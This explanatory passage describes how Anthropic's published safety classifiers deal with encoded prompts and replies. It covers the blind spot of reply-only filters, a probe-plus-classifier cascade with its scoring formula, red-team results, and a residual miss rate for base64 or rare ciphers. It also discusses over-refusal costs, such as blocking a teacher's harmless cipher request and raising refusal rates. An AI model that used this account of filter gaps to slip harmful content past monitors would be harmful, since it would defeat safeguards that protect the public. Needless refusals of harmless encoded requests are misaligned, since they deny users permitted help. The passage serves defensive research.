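Anthropic's published filters handle encoded text mainly by refusing it or by checking the model's reply in context, and less by decoding the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one filter for prompts and another for replies, both built to block help with chemical and other weapons. The researchers trained both filters on synthetic examples, which they varied using methods such as translation and rewording.

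They also trained the prompt filter to block attempts to set up coded communication, or to disguise the reply so that nobody could understand it without seeing the prompt. This can work for a private code that no decoding program would recognise, because the filter only has to detect that the prompt sets one up. But it may also block a teacher's request for help inventing a cipher for a puzzle.

The reply filter judged replies without seeing the prompt, so it could miss the meaning of a reply written in a code that the prompt had defined. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with one that reads the reply together with the prompt as the model writes. They note that seeing the prompt matters less for base64, which a filter can understand without it. In tests where people tried to get past the filters, the new one had about half as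 many serious failures per thousand attempts.

A filter that reads everything is expensive, so the final version starts with a linear probe on the protected model's activations. The probe runs on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate language model. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the language model tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. The combination used 3.5% of the extra computation that the 2025 design needed. The probe also keeps running during the reply, so it can respond to a message that the model decodes partway through.

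This design covers more ways of decoding than DecipherGuard does, but the probe and the classifier still need training examples to learn to recognise harm in encoded text. Cunningham and colleagues do not report detection rates for individual encodings in their main results, so the design's miss rate on harmful text encoded in base64 or with a rare shift is unknown.

Users who disguise text may also get much worse answers, even from a model that can read the encoding. When Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions using two methods of disguising text, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Developers can measure this loss with harmless questions.

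The 2025 filters increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The 2026 system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial. That is a low rate of false alarms for ordinary users, but it is weak evidence about how the system treats encoded text, which is probably rare. If one message in 10,000 contained harmless encoded text, refusing all of them would add only 0.01 percentage points to the total.
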